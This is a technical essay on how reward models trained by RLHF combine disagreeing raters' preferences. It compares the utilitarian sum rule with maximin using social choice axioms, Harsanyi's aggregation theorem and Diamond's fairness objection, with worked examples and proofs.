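# Sum or Maximin: Which Welfare Axioms Should Govern a Reward Learned from Disagreeing Raters?

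## Disagreeing raters, one reward, and two rules for combining them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments of what the systems produce. A developer shows raters (many papers call them annotators) pairs of responses to the same prompt, which is a question or instruction, and records which response each rater prefers. The developer then fits a scoring function to those choices and trains the language model to write responses that score highly. The scoring function gives each response a single number. Raters often disagree, so that number reflects some balance between their opinions, whether or not anyone chose the balance deliberately.

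Economists and philosophers worked on this problem long before language models existed. Their field, social choice theory, studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Two of its best-known proposals are to choose the option with the highest total utility and to choose the option that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible. Applied to the same raters and responses, the two can give different results.

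### From comparisons to a trained model

The scoring function is called a reward model. It is usually a language model itself, altered so that it outputs a number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ where it would otherwise output text. Raters never supply that number. They supply comparisons, so developers need an assumption that links the two, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It makes the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ depend on the difference between the two scores:

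$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every response's score changes none of the predictions.

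Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y^+$ for the response a rater preferred and $y^-$ for the one the rater turned down, this amounts to minimising the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-))}\Big)$$

A comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the model gets it right by two points, and about 2.13 if the model gets it wrong by the same margin. Training therefore adjusts the parameters mostly in response to the comparisons that the model gets badly wrong.

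The second stage trains the language model itself. Mathematically a language model is a policy $\pi$, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before any reward training, and looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

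where $D$ is the distribution of training prompts. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference policy: the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as the new one favours responses that the old one would rarely have written. The penalty is there because raters judged only a sample of responses, and the reward model's scores for text far from that sample are not worth much.

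The size of $\beta$ matters more than one might expect. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that writes the penalty weight as $1/\beta$, give the exact solution to this problem. In the notation used here it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So a lead in reward multiplies the odds of one response against another, and a small $\beta$ makes the multiplier enormous.

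### When the raters disagree

Disagreement is common even among careful, well-educated raters. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts with at least a master's degree compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts choosing the better report in each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. Agreement was higher for law and science, and lower for the arts and daily life. The researchers had removed weak reports beforehand, so the reports in each pair were close in quality. Raters would presumably disagree less on a dataset that pairs good answers with obviously bad ones.

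A lot of disagreement between raters doesn't look like noise. If all raters shared one underlying opinion and sometimes slipped, the Bradley-Terry model would be doing ordinary statistics, and the slips would average out with more data. But *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several raters per comparison and found that preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. When the researchers sorted samples of these cases by cause, over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a vague prompt. For example, raters split over two responses to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, so the percentages are rough, but they would have to be very wrong for noise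 to be the main cause.

The choice of raters also matters. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed the first of those datasets, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the raters within each group agreed, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Some of these reversals could be due to chance, since only two raters from each group judged each pair. The reversals cancelled out in the averages, so the ranking of the six tested models was the same with either group's labels. Jha conjectures that reward models inherit the difference between the groups because they learn from individual comparisons, but the experiments did not cover reward training.

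Many datasets cannot show disagreement between raters because only one person judged each prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, list two widely used datasets built this way and present a new one in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. In one of their examples, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on the user's faith and others want a secular one, so it is hard to say what a "correct" score would be.

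A small example shows how a single reward handles such a split. Two raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ and a third prefers $y'$ to $y$. The logistic loss is lowest when the model predicts a two-thirds chance of $y$ winning, which requires the reward for $y$ to exceed the reward for $y'$ by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the three raters share one opinion and the third made a mistake, this gap is an estimate of that opinion, though a poor one because it rests on three data points. If instead the first two would always pick $y$ and the third would always pick $y'$, the gap is a compromise determined by the loss function and matches no rater's preferences. The labels and the fitted gap are the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the fit which case applies.

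In this sense, as Halpern and colleagues put it, reward modelling becomes a form of preference aggregation once raters really disagree. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, make the same point about machine learning generally, writing that a loss function fitted to many people's preferences is an aggregation rule, whether or not its designer thought of it as one. When comparisons are pooled from many raters, the implicit rule is close to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method that is neither of the two rules compared here. Developers are aware of the problem. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI project that collected about 1,000 people's views on contested prompts, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) write that any single score encodes a particular compromise when preferences split, and that there is no one correct way to aggregate them.

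The compromise also weakens when the policy is trained on the reward. With the 0.69-point lead and $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution multiplies the odds of $y$ against $y'$ by $e^{0.69/0.1} = 2^{10}$, about a thousand. If the reference policy wrote the two responses equally often, the trained policy would write the third rater's favourite roughly once for every thousand times it wrote the other. Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, and $\beta$ varies, but the shift towards the majority's response is clear enough. Many developers also take a majority vote before fitting anything, as Lv and colleagues did, which makes a two-to-one split look the same as a unanimous verdict in the training data. To compare rules, it is therefore reasonable to treat reward training as picking one response per prompt, and to ask which one it should pick.

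### Adding up, or protecting the lowest

A rater's utility for a response is a number representing how good that rater considers the response. With ordinal utility, only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 9, 7 and 5 for three responses mean the same as scores of 100, 2 and 1. With cardinal utility, the relative sizes of the gaps also matter, so 9, 7 and 5 mean that the step from worst to middle is as large an improvement as the step from middle to best. The zero point and unit of cardinal utility are still arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

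A single comparison gives only ordinal information. The Bradley-Terry model gets cardinal information from many comparisons by converting win frequencies into distances, so a response that wins 88% of the time is further ahead than one that wins 73% of the time. These distances are only as reliable as the logistic assumption behind them. For example, a rater who always picks the slightly better response would seem to have an enormous preference for it.

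With either kind of utility, we still can't tell whether one rater's 7 is better than another rater's 5. Both rules below rely on some comparison of this kind between people, and in the example we assume for now that such comparisons are valid.

In the earlier example of the grieving user, response A speaks warmly and at length about faith, response B gives plain practical advice, and response C offers general consolation with a passing mention of prayer. Raters 1 and 2 are religious and rater 3 is not. The numbers are invented.

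| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 3 |

The three rater columns form a utility profile, a table that gives every rater's utility for every response. Write $u_i(y)$ for rater $i$'s utility for response $y$. The sum rule chooses the response with the highest total:

$$\arg\max_y \sum_i u_i(y)$$

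The sum rule is the utilitarian rule, which economists often name after Jeremy Bentham. With a fixed set of raters, totals and averages give the same ranking, so a developer who averages raters' scores is using the sum rule. The rule picks A, which totals 18, compared with 15 for B and 16 for C.

The maximin rule chooses the response whose lowest utility is highest:

$$\arg\max_y \min_i u_i(y)$$

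The maximin rule is usually named after John Rawls, who argued that a just society arranges its basic institutions to benefit the worst-off, though his principle concerned goods such as income and opportunities rather than utility. Maximin picks B, where the lowest utility is 5, compared with 3 under C and 1 under A.

Moving from B to A gives rater 1 four more points and rater 2 three more, and takes four from rater 3. The sum rule ranks A above B because the total rises by three points. The maximin rule ranks B above A, and would still do so if raters 1 and 2 each gained a thousand points. The sum rule has the opposite problem, since it can favor a response that is arbitrarily bad for rater 3 if enough other raters are satisfied. Rater 3 has the lowest utility under every response (tied with the others under B), so the maximin ranking of B, then C, then A is rater 3's own ranking. Raters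 1 and 2 share the sum rule's ranking of A, then C, then B.

Maximin compares responses only by their lowest utility, so it can overlook improvements for other raters. Suppose we add a response D with utilities (7, 5, 5). Its lowest utility is 5, the same as B's, so maximin rates the two as equally good, even though D is better for rater 1 and no worse for the others. Leximin, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1970, breaks such ties. It sorts each response's utilities from lowest to highest and compares the lowest first, then the second-lowest, and so on until two differ. B sorts to (5, 5, 5) and D to (5, 5, 7), so leximin ranks D higher on the third comparison. The original three responses have no tie for the highest minimum, so leximin picks B from them, as maximin does.

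Most people who look at the table have a favourite, but they don't all have the same one. Social choice theorists try to resolve such disagreements by stating axioms, which are general conditions on how a rule should behave across all possible profiles, and proving which rules satisfy them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) belongs to a recent line of work that applies the same approach to reward models. The classic theorems assume the table is known, but a developer has to infer it from clicks, and small errors can change which option a rule should pick. If rater 1's true utility for A is 6 rather than 9, the sum rule should have picked C. If rater 3's true utility for B is 2 rather than 5, the maximin rule should have picked C too. Which axioms could decide between A and B, and do they still apply when the nine numbers are estimates?

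## The axioms both rules satisfy and the one that separates them

In the example with three raters, the sum rule picks A and the maximin rule picks B, so it would be natural to guess that the two rules rest on quite different principles. In fact they have most of their principles in common. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, show that both rules satisfy the same four axioms and that a fifth axiom, which comes in two versions, separates them. The four axioms plus one version give exactly the sum rule, and the four plus the other version give exactly maximin. (One of the four needs a small repair before this is true.)

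The setting is a single prompt with a finite list of responses and $n \geq 2$ raters. Utilities are numbers from some interval, such as 1 to 10 or the whole real line. A rule $\varphi$ takes a utility profile $\mathbf{u}$ and returns a set $\varphi(\mathbf{u})$ of responses, because responses can tie. If two responses share the highest total, the sum rule chooses both.

### Four axioms in common

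Nonemptiness requires $\varphi(\mathbf{u}) \neq \emptyset$ for every profile, so the rule always chooses something. Both rules satisfy it because any finite list of totals, or of lowest utilities, has a largest member.

Anonymity requires that the raters' names make no difference. If $\sigma$ is a permutation of the raters and $\mathbf{u}_\sigma$ is the profile in which rater $i$ holds the utilities that belonged to rater $\sigma(i)$, then

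$$\varphi(\mathbf{u}_\sigma) = \varphi(\mathbf{u})$$

Swapping raters 1 and 3 in the example turns A's utilities from (9, 8, 1) into (1, 8, 9). The total is still 18 and the lowest is still 1. The swap also leaves the totals and lowest utilities of B and C unchanged, so the sum rule still picks A and maximin still picks B.

Unanimity concerns responses that every rater likes at least as much as any other. Write

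$$M(\mathbf{u}) = \{\,y : u_i(y) \geq u_i(z) \text{ for every rater } i \text{ and every response } z\,\}$$

The axiom requires that $\varphi(\mathbf{u}) \subseteq M(\mathbf{u})$ whenever $M(\mathbf{u})$ is not empty. In the example, raters 1 and 2 like A best and rater 3 likes B best, so $M(\mathbf{u})$ is empty and the axiom does not restrict the choice. If rater 3's utility for A were 6 instead of 1, A would be everyone's favourite and both rules would choose it, with a total utility of 23 and a lowest utility of 6.

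The small repair is needed because maximin doesn't always satisfy unanimity in this form. Suppose the only responses are B and the response D from earlier, which has utilities (7, 5, 5) and ties with B under maximin. Maximin chooses both, but only D is best for every rater. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos mistakenly list maximin as satisfying the axiom, but the error is harmless because, as they point out, their proofs use unanimity only at profiles where all the raters have identical utilities. We can therefore use weak unanimity, which requires that $\varphi(\mathbf{u}) \subseteq M(\mathbf{u})$ whenever $u_i = u_j$ for all raters $i$ and $j$. Maximin satisfies this because when all the raters give a response the same utility, that utility is also its lowest.

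Continuity, the last of the four axioms, requires that for each response $y$ the set of profiles at which the rule chooses $y$ is closed. That is, if a sequence of profiles converges to $\mathbf{u}$ and the rule chooses $y$ at every profile in the sequence, it also chooses $y$ at $\mathbf{u}$. In the example, the sum rule keeps choosing A as rater 1's utility for A falls gradually from 9 to 7. At exactly 7, A and C tie on 16 points and the rule returns both, so it still chooses A, as continuity requires. Similarly, if rater 3's utility for B falls from 5 to 3, B and C tie with a lowest utility of 3, and maximin returns both. Just past either tie, the rule chooses only C, which continuity allows.

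Continuity also explains why we can't repair unanimity by adjusting maximin to satisfy the strict form instead. If D has utilities (7, 5, 4.99), maximin chooses B alone. As 4.99 rises to 5, continuity requires the rule to keep B, but strict unanimity requires it to drop B. Leximin drops B, so it violates continuity. Older comparisons therefore divide the axioms differently. Maskin's *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* compares the sum rule with leximin, which share anonymity and the strong Pareto axiom, among other conditions, but differ on conditions that include continuity. The sum rule and the Rawlsian rule therefore share continuity only if the Rawlsian rule is maximin rather than leximin.

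### Two versions of consistency

Suppose the right profile is either $\mathbf{u}$ or $\mathbf{v}$, but nobody knows yet which. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos use the example of two colleagues who must decide whether to work in a laboratory or a café when their utilities depend on the weather. For a developer, the two profiles might be the raters' utilities under two readings of an ambiguous prompt. If the rule chooses $y$ under both profiles, it seems reasonable to choose $y$ without waiting to find out which profile is right.

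Turning this into an axiom takes a single profile that represents the situation before anyone knows. One option is to average. Objective expected consistency requires that whenever $\varphi(\mathbf{u})$ and $\varphi(\mathbf{v})$ overlap,

$$\varphi(\mathbf{u}) \cap \varphi(\mathbf{v}) \subseteq \varphi\big(p\,\mathbf{u} + (1-p)\,\mathbf{v}\big) \quad \text{for every } p \in (0,1)$$

Each entry of the combined profile is a rater's expected utility when all the raters agree that $\mathbf{u}$ has probability $p$, as they might after hearing a weather forecast or before a coin toss.

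The other option is for cases where nobody has any probability to go on. Each rater then takes the lower of the two utilities for each response, which gives the profile $\mathbf{u} \wedge \mathbf{v}$ with entries $\min\{u_i(y), v_i(y)\}$. Minimum consistency requires that

$$\varphi(\mathbf{u}) \cap \varphi(\mathbf{v}) \subseteq \varphi(\mathbf{u} \wedge \mathbf{v})$$

The sum rule satisfies the averaging version because a response's total at the averaged profile is the same weighted average of its two original totals. If $y$ has the highest total at both profiles, it also has the highest total at their average. Maximin satisfies the minimum version because a response's lowest utility at $\mathbf{u} \wedge \mathbf{v}$ is the smaller of its lowest utilities at $\mathbf{u}$ and at $\mathbf{v}$. If $y$'s lowest utility is at least as high as every other response's at both profiles, the same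 is true at $\mathbf{u} \wedge \mathbf{v}$.

But each rule fails the other's axiom, as examples with two raters and two responses show. For maximin, let response A have utilities (0, 4) at one profile and (4, 0) at the other, while response B has (1, 1) at both. Maximin chooses B at both profiles, since A always leaves one rater with 0. If we average the two profiles equally, A has (2, 2) and B still has (1, 1), so maximin switches to A. For the sum rule, let A have (3, 0) at one profile and (0, 3) at the other, again with B at (1, 1). The sum rule chooses A at both profiles, since A's total is 3 and B's is 2. If we instead take each rater's minimum across the two profiles, A falls to (0, 0) and the sum rule switches to B.

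In maximin's case, if a fair coin decides between the profiles, both raters expect more from A than from B before the toss, so someone who picks B in advance overrides them both. A defender of maximin could reply that nobody receives the 2 points in the averaged profile, because after the toss one rater has 4 and the other has nothing. A defender of the sum rule could similarly reply that the profile in which A gives (0, 0) can't occur, since A gives one of the two raters 3 points whichever profile is right. Both axioms therefore depend on the idea that a combined profile can be the right basis for a choice made in advance, even though it doesn't describe a possible outcome. The best-known defence of averaging comes from the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about expected utility.

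Whether to evaluate before or after the uncertainty resolves was already a central question in Myerson's *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981). He studied functions that choose from a convex set of possible utility allocations. A linearity condition and Pareto optimality together force such a function to be utilitarian. A concavity condition, together with Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, allows both utilitarian and egalitarian functions. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos add two theorems for ordinary utility tables. The theorems use the same axioms except for consistency, and their proofs are short enough to go through in full.

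### Why averaging leads to the sum rule

Both proofs work by making the raters look alike. If we rotate the three raters in the running example, so that each takes over the next one's utilities, we get three profiles, counting the original.

| Response | Original | One rotation | Two rotations | Average of the three | Minimum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 8, 1) | (8, 1, 9) | (1, 9, 8) | (6, 6, 6) | (1, 1, 1) |
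| B | (5, 5, 5) | (5, 5, 5) | (5, 5, 5) | (5, 5, 5) | (5, 5, 5) |
| C | (7, 6, 3) | (6, 3, 7) | (3, 7, 6) | (5.33, 5.33, 5.33) | (3, 3, 3) |

Suppose a rule satisfies anonymity, weak unanimity and objective expected consistency, and chooses B at the original profile. By anonymity, it also chooses B at the two rotated profiles. By consistency, it chooses B at the average of the first two profiles, and then at the average of all three, which puts weight 2/3 on the first average and 1/3 on the third profile. But at the average of all three, every rater has a utility of 6 for A, 5 for B and 5.33 for C, so weak unanimity allows only A. The rule therefore can't have chosen B at the original profile. The same reasoning excludes C, and since nonemptiness requires the rule to choose something, it chooses A.

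The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose $y \in \varphi(\mathbf{u})$. By anonymity, the rule also chooses $y$ at each of the $n$ rotations of $\mathbf{u}$. If it chooses $y$ at the average of the first $m$ rotations, then consistency with $p = m/(m+1)$ extends this to the average of the first $m+1$, so by induction it chooses $y$ at the average of all $n$. Call that average $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$. Over a full round of rotations, each rater holds every rater's utilities exactly once, so for every rater $i$ and response $z$

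$$\bar{u}_i(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j(z)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $i$, so all the raters have identical utilities. By weak unanimity, $y$ has the highest average, and therefore the highest total. So the rule chooses only options that the sum rule also chooses.

Continuity ensures that the rule also chooses every tied response. Suppose $y$ shares the highest total at $\mathbf{u}$. If we add $1/m$ to every rater's utility for $y$ and change nothing else, $y$ alone has the highest total. By the first half of the proof, the rule can then choose nothing else, and by nonemptiness it chooses $y$. As $m$ grows, these profiles converge to $\mathbf{u}$, so continuity gives $y \in \varphi(\mathbf{u})$. On a bounded scale, a rater who has given $y$ 10 out of 10 can't raise that mark. We can instead mix $\mathbf{u}$ with a profile where everyone gives $y$ the top mark and every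 other response the bottom mark, giving that profile weight $1/m$, and the same argument applies.

Ties need separate treatment in related theorems too. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) showed that, in the two-person case, the choice functions satisfying the conditions of Myerson's linearity result are exactly the utilitarian ones that break ties in an egalitarian way.

In the averaged profile, each rater's utility is what that rater could expect if a fair draw decided whose place they would take. Anonymity and averaging together therefore amount to something like a veil of ignorance, the thought experiment in which people choose without knowing who they will turn out to be. The proof also involves assigning rater 3's utilities to rater 1 and averaging them with rater 1's own, which makes sense only if the two raters' utilities are comparable.

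### The same proof with minima

The same argument works for maximin, with the minimum in place of the average. Suppose a rule that satisfies anonymity, weak unanimity and minimum consistency chooses A in the example. By anonymity, it chooses A at all three rotations, and by two applications of minimum consistency, it also chooses A at the profile in the table's last column. But every rater there has a utility of 1 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C, so weak unanimity allows only B, which is a contradiction.

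In general, if $y \in \varphi(\mathbf{u})$, the rule also chooses $y$ at the profile made of the minima over all $n$ rotations, where every rater's utility for a response $z$ is

$$\min_{j} u_j(z)$$

The raters are identical again, so by weak unanimity $y$ must have the highest minimum utility. If $y$ is tied with other responses, adding $1/m$ to every rater's utility for $y$ raises its minimum by $1/m$ and puts it ahead of them. Continuity then completes the proof. Each rater now evaluates a response as if certain to end up in the worst position under it, instead of in a position assigned by a fair draw.

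No rule can therefore satisfy both consistency axioms along with nonemptiness, anonymity and weak unanimity. In the example, averaging would force such a rule to choose only A, while taking minima would force it to choose only B.

### Whether each axiom is needed

To show that a theorem needs an axiom, one finds a rule that fails that axiom and satisfies all the others. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos list seven rules for this purpose. One returns $M(\mathbf{u})$, the responses that are best for every rater, and returns nothing if there are none. Another returns the favourites of a single rater, whom economists call the dictator. A third chooses the response with the lowest total. The other four are the sum rule, maximin, and a version of each that breaks ties by a fixed order and so returns only one response.

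Of these seven rules, only the lowest-total rule fails unanimity. It also fails minimum consistency, so we can't use it to show that the maximin theorem needs unanimity. (Suppose A has (2, 2) at both profiles, and B has (5, 0) at one and (0, 5) at the other. A has the lower total at both profiles, but B has the lower total once we take minima.) We can show this with another rule, included in the table, that always returns every response.

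| Rule | Nonemptiness | Anonymity | Weak unanimity | Continuity | Objective expected consistency | Minimum consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous favourites only | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dictator | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lowest total | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Every response | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Sum rule, fixed tie-break | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
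| Maximin, fixed tie-break | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Sum rule | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Maximin | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The first row suggests that nonemptiness is a substantive requirement. A developer can satisfy both consistency axioms by choosing a response only when all the raters share a favourite and leaving other prompts undecided. The two rules conflict because the model has to respond to the grieving user somehow. The dictator rule, which follows one rater and ignores the rest, also satisfies both consistency axioms.

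### When raters hold different beliefs

Objective expected consistency assumes that all raters assign the same probability to each profile. Raters often don't, and someone judging medical advice, for example, is partly reporting a belief about whether it would work. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos therefore consider a stronger axiom, subjective expected consistency, in which each rater $i$ assigns a personal probability $p_i \in (0,1)$ to the profile $\mathbf{u}$ and $1-p_i$ to $\mathbf{v}$. Rater $i$'s expected utility for a response $z$ is $p_i u_i(z) + (1-p_i) v_i(z)$. If the rule chooses $y$ at both $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, the axiom requires it to choose $y$ at the profile of these expected utilities too, whatever the raters' probabilities are.

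No rule satisfies this axiom together with nonemptiness, anonymity and unanimity. The proof needs only Jeremy and John, with invented utilities. When it is sunny, Jeremy gets 4 from the laboratory and 0 from the café, and John gets 0 from the laboratory and 4 from the café. When it rains, they swap utilities, so by anonymity the rule chooses the same places in both kinds of weather. By nonemptiness, it chooses at least one.

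Now suppose Jeremy thinks the chance of sun is 75% and John thinks it is 25%. Jeremy expects $0.75 \times 4 = 3$ from the laboratory and 1 from the café. John, who likes the laboratory when it rains, also expects 3 from the laboratory and 1 from the café. By unanimity the rule chooses only the laboratory, so the place it chose in both kinds of weather must be the laboratory. But we can also swap their beliefs, so that Jeremy expects rain and John expects sun. Both then expect 1 from the laboratory and 3 from the café, and the same reasoning shows that the place must be the café. It can't be both. (Adding people who are indifferent between the two places extends the argument to larger groups.)

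The problem arises because Jeremy and John agree for incompatible reasons. Each wants the laboratory because he expects the weather in which he enjoys it, and once they see the weather they will disagree again. It's doubtful that a rule should follow this kind of agreement, so the problem could lie with unanimity as easily as with consistency. Some economists have responded to similar results by weakening the Pareto axiom for choices under uncertainty.

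The same problem arises under other sets of axioms. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in 1995, proved related impossibility theorems for people with different beliefs. Mongin and Pivato (2018) treat the difficulty as a major objection to Harsanyi's theorems, which do not extend well to the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, where probabilities are personal and which economists regard as standard. In reward training, the averaging argument for the sum rule therefore covers uncertainty only where the raters agree on the probabilities or the developer supplies a single set for all of them.

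### What the four axioms leave open

The sum rule and maximin are also not the only rules that satisfy the four shared axioms. Gonzalez and Huynh (2026), in *Consistency in collective decision-making under uncertainty*, replace the two consistency axioms with a general one. Let $F$ be any method of combining a rater's utilities across possible situations, as long as it is continuous, ignores the order of its inputs and gives a higher result when every input rises. Their axiom, aggregation consistency, requires that if a rule chooses the same set of responses in every situation, it also chooses that set once $F$ has combined the situations into one profile. Given the four shared axioms, the rule must then choose the responses that maximise

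$$F\big(u_1(y), \dots, u_n(y)\big)$$

The proof repeats the rotation argument with $F$ in place of the average or the minimum. The result is the sum rule if $F$ is the ordinary average, maximin if $F$ is the minimum, and maximax if $F$ is the maximum. Maximax depends only on the happiest rater and has few supporters.

Many other choices of $F$ are possible. One family transforms each utility with an increasing function $g$, averages the results and applies the inverse of $g$. When $g$ is the logarithm and all utilities are positive, this gives the geometric mean, which ranks responses by the product of their utilities. In the running example the products are 72 for A, 125 for B and 126 for C, so this rule chooses C. Each of the three responses is therefore chosen by some rule that treats the raters equally, respects unanimous agreement and satisfies continuity, so the four shared axioms can't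 rule out any of them.

Only the fifth axiom separates the two rules. Gonzalez and Huynh argue that we must combine utilities across people the same way we combine them across uncertain situations, so a developer who averages over uncertainty should sum over raters. They call this consistency requirement mild, but the case for the sum depends almost entirely on it, and it isn't obvious that the two kinds of combination should match. A person might accept a gamble between 9 points and 1 point for themselves but still object to a response that gives 9 points to rater 1 and 1 point to rater 3.

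## Averaging over chance: the argument from expected utility

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, strengthened the case for the sum rule with an argument that doesn't need an axiom treating other people like uncertain situations. He assumed that each person ranks gambles in the way economists consider rational, that the social ranking does so too, and that the social ranking is indifferent whenever every person is. It follows that the social ranking must be based on a weighted sum of people's utilities.

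The argument looks well suited to language models, because a policy is a gamble. It gives every response to a prompt a probability, and what a rater gets depends on the draw. Jeremy and John, in the earlier example, wanted the same thing because they held different beliefs. That problem doesn't arise for this kind of chance, since the model sets the probabilities and nobody has to guess them.

### The theorem and its proof

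A lottery $p$ gives each response $y$ a probability $p(y)$. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM for short) proposed axioms for ranking lotteries. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and it must satisfy independence, which requires for all lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$ and every $\lambda \in (0,1]$ that

$$p \succeq q \iff \lambda p + (1-\lambda) r \succeq \lambda q + (1-\lambda) r$$

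The idea is that if both options carry the same chance of ending in $r$, that chance shouldn't affect the comparison. Anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Harsanyi's premises are then:

1. Each rater $i$ satisfies the VNM axioms, and so ranks lotteries by $U_i(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,u_i(y)$.
2. The social ranking (for us, the developer's) satisfies them too, and so ranks lotteries by $W(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,w(y)$ for some function $w$.
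3. If every rater is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the social ranking. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

The conclusion is that there are weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a constant $c$ such that

$$W(p) = \sum_i a_i\, U_i(p) + c$$

The proof is short. By premise 3, two lotteries that give every rater the same expected utility have the same social value. So $W(p)$ depends only on the list $U(p) = (U_1(p), \dots, U_n(p))$, and we can write $W(p) = f(U(p))$. If we now mix two lotteries, every expected value averages in the same proportions, both for the raters and for $W$. For any two lists $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ that some lottery produces, this gives

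$$f\big(\lambda \mathbf{a} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{b}\big) = \lambda f(\mathbf{a}) + (1-\lambda) f(\mathbf{b})$$

So $f$ changes at a constant rate along each straight line. Its graph must be flat, like a tilted plane, and the weight $a_i$ is its slope in rater $i$'s direction.

d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, point out that the premises allow some weights to be zero or negative, and that replacing Pareto indifference with the strong Pareto axiom makes them all positive. The weights may also fail to be unique, as in the running example. The utilities of raters 1 and 3 add up to 10 under each of A, B and C, so the total is always 10 plus rater 2's utility. Weights of (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0) therefore rank every lottery over the three responses identically, and it is impossible to tell from the ranking whether the developer counts all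 the raters or only rater 2. The weights become unique (up to a common factor) if, for each rater, there are two lotteries between which only that rater has a preference.

Any rule other than a weighted sum conflicts with either expected utility or the Pareto axiom for lotteries. An example is the rule that multiplies utilities, which gave A 72, B 125 and C 126. A coin toss between A and B gives the raters expected utilities of 7, 6.5 and 3, compared with 7, 6 and 3 from C, so it is better for rater 2 and no worse for the others. If the developer averages the products, the coin toss scores 98.5 and ranks below C, which violates strong Pareto. If the developer multiplies the expected utilities instead, the coin toss scores 136.5 and ranks above C. But it then also ranks above both A and B, which is impossible under expected utility because an average can't exceed both of the numbers being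 averaged.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about how a future AI should combine everyone's preferences, argues that people who dislike adding utilities should accept it anyway, because any alternative can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. This is true only if the AI ranks lotteries by expected utility. A developer who instead multiplies the raters' expected utilities never picks an option that all the raters consider worse than another available option. That developer has to give up premise 2, so the case for adding utilities depends heavily on how plausible premise 2 is.

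### Fairness and the coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond criticized that premise in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's paper. Suppose response X gives rater 1 a utility of 4 and rater 2 a utility of 0, while Y does the reverse. If the developer treats the raters equally, X and Y are equally good. Independence then requires the developer to be indifferent between X and a coin toss between X and Y, because replacing X with an equally good response half the time can't make a difference. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives rater 2 a chance of getting 4.

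The conflict doesn't depend on the details of his example. *Social preferences and expected utility* (2023) cites a 2012 result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine that aversion to unequal prospects conflicts with even a weak form of independence in a model with a single fair coin flip.

Harsanyi held his position in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), which calls the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, one of the "absolutely compelling rationality requirements for serious policy decisions". His defenders can add that one person ends up with 4 and another with nothing whether or not a coin is tossed. If rater 2 would resent not having had a chance, that resentment is part of how good X is for rater 2 and should already be counted in the 0.

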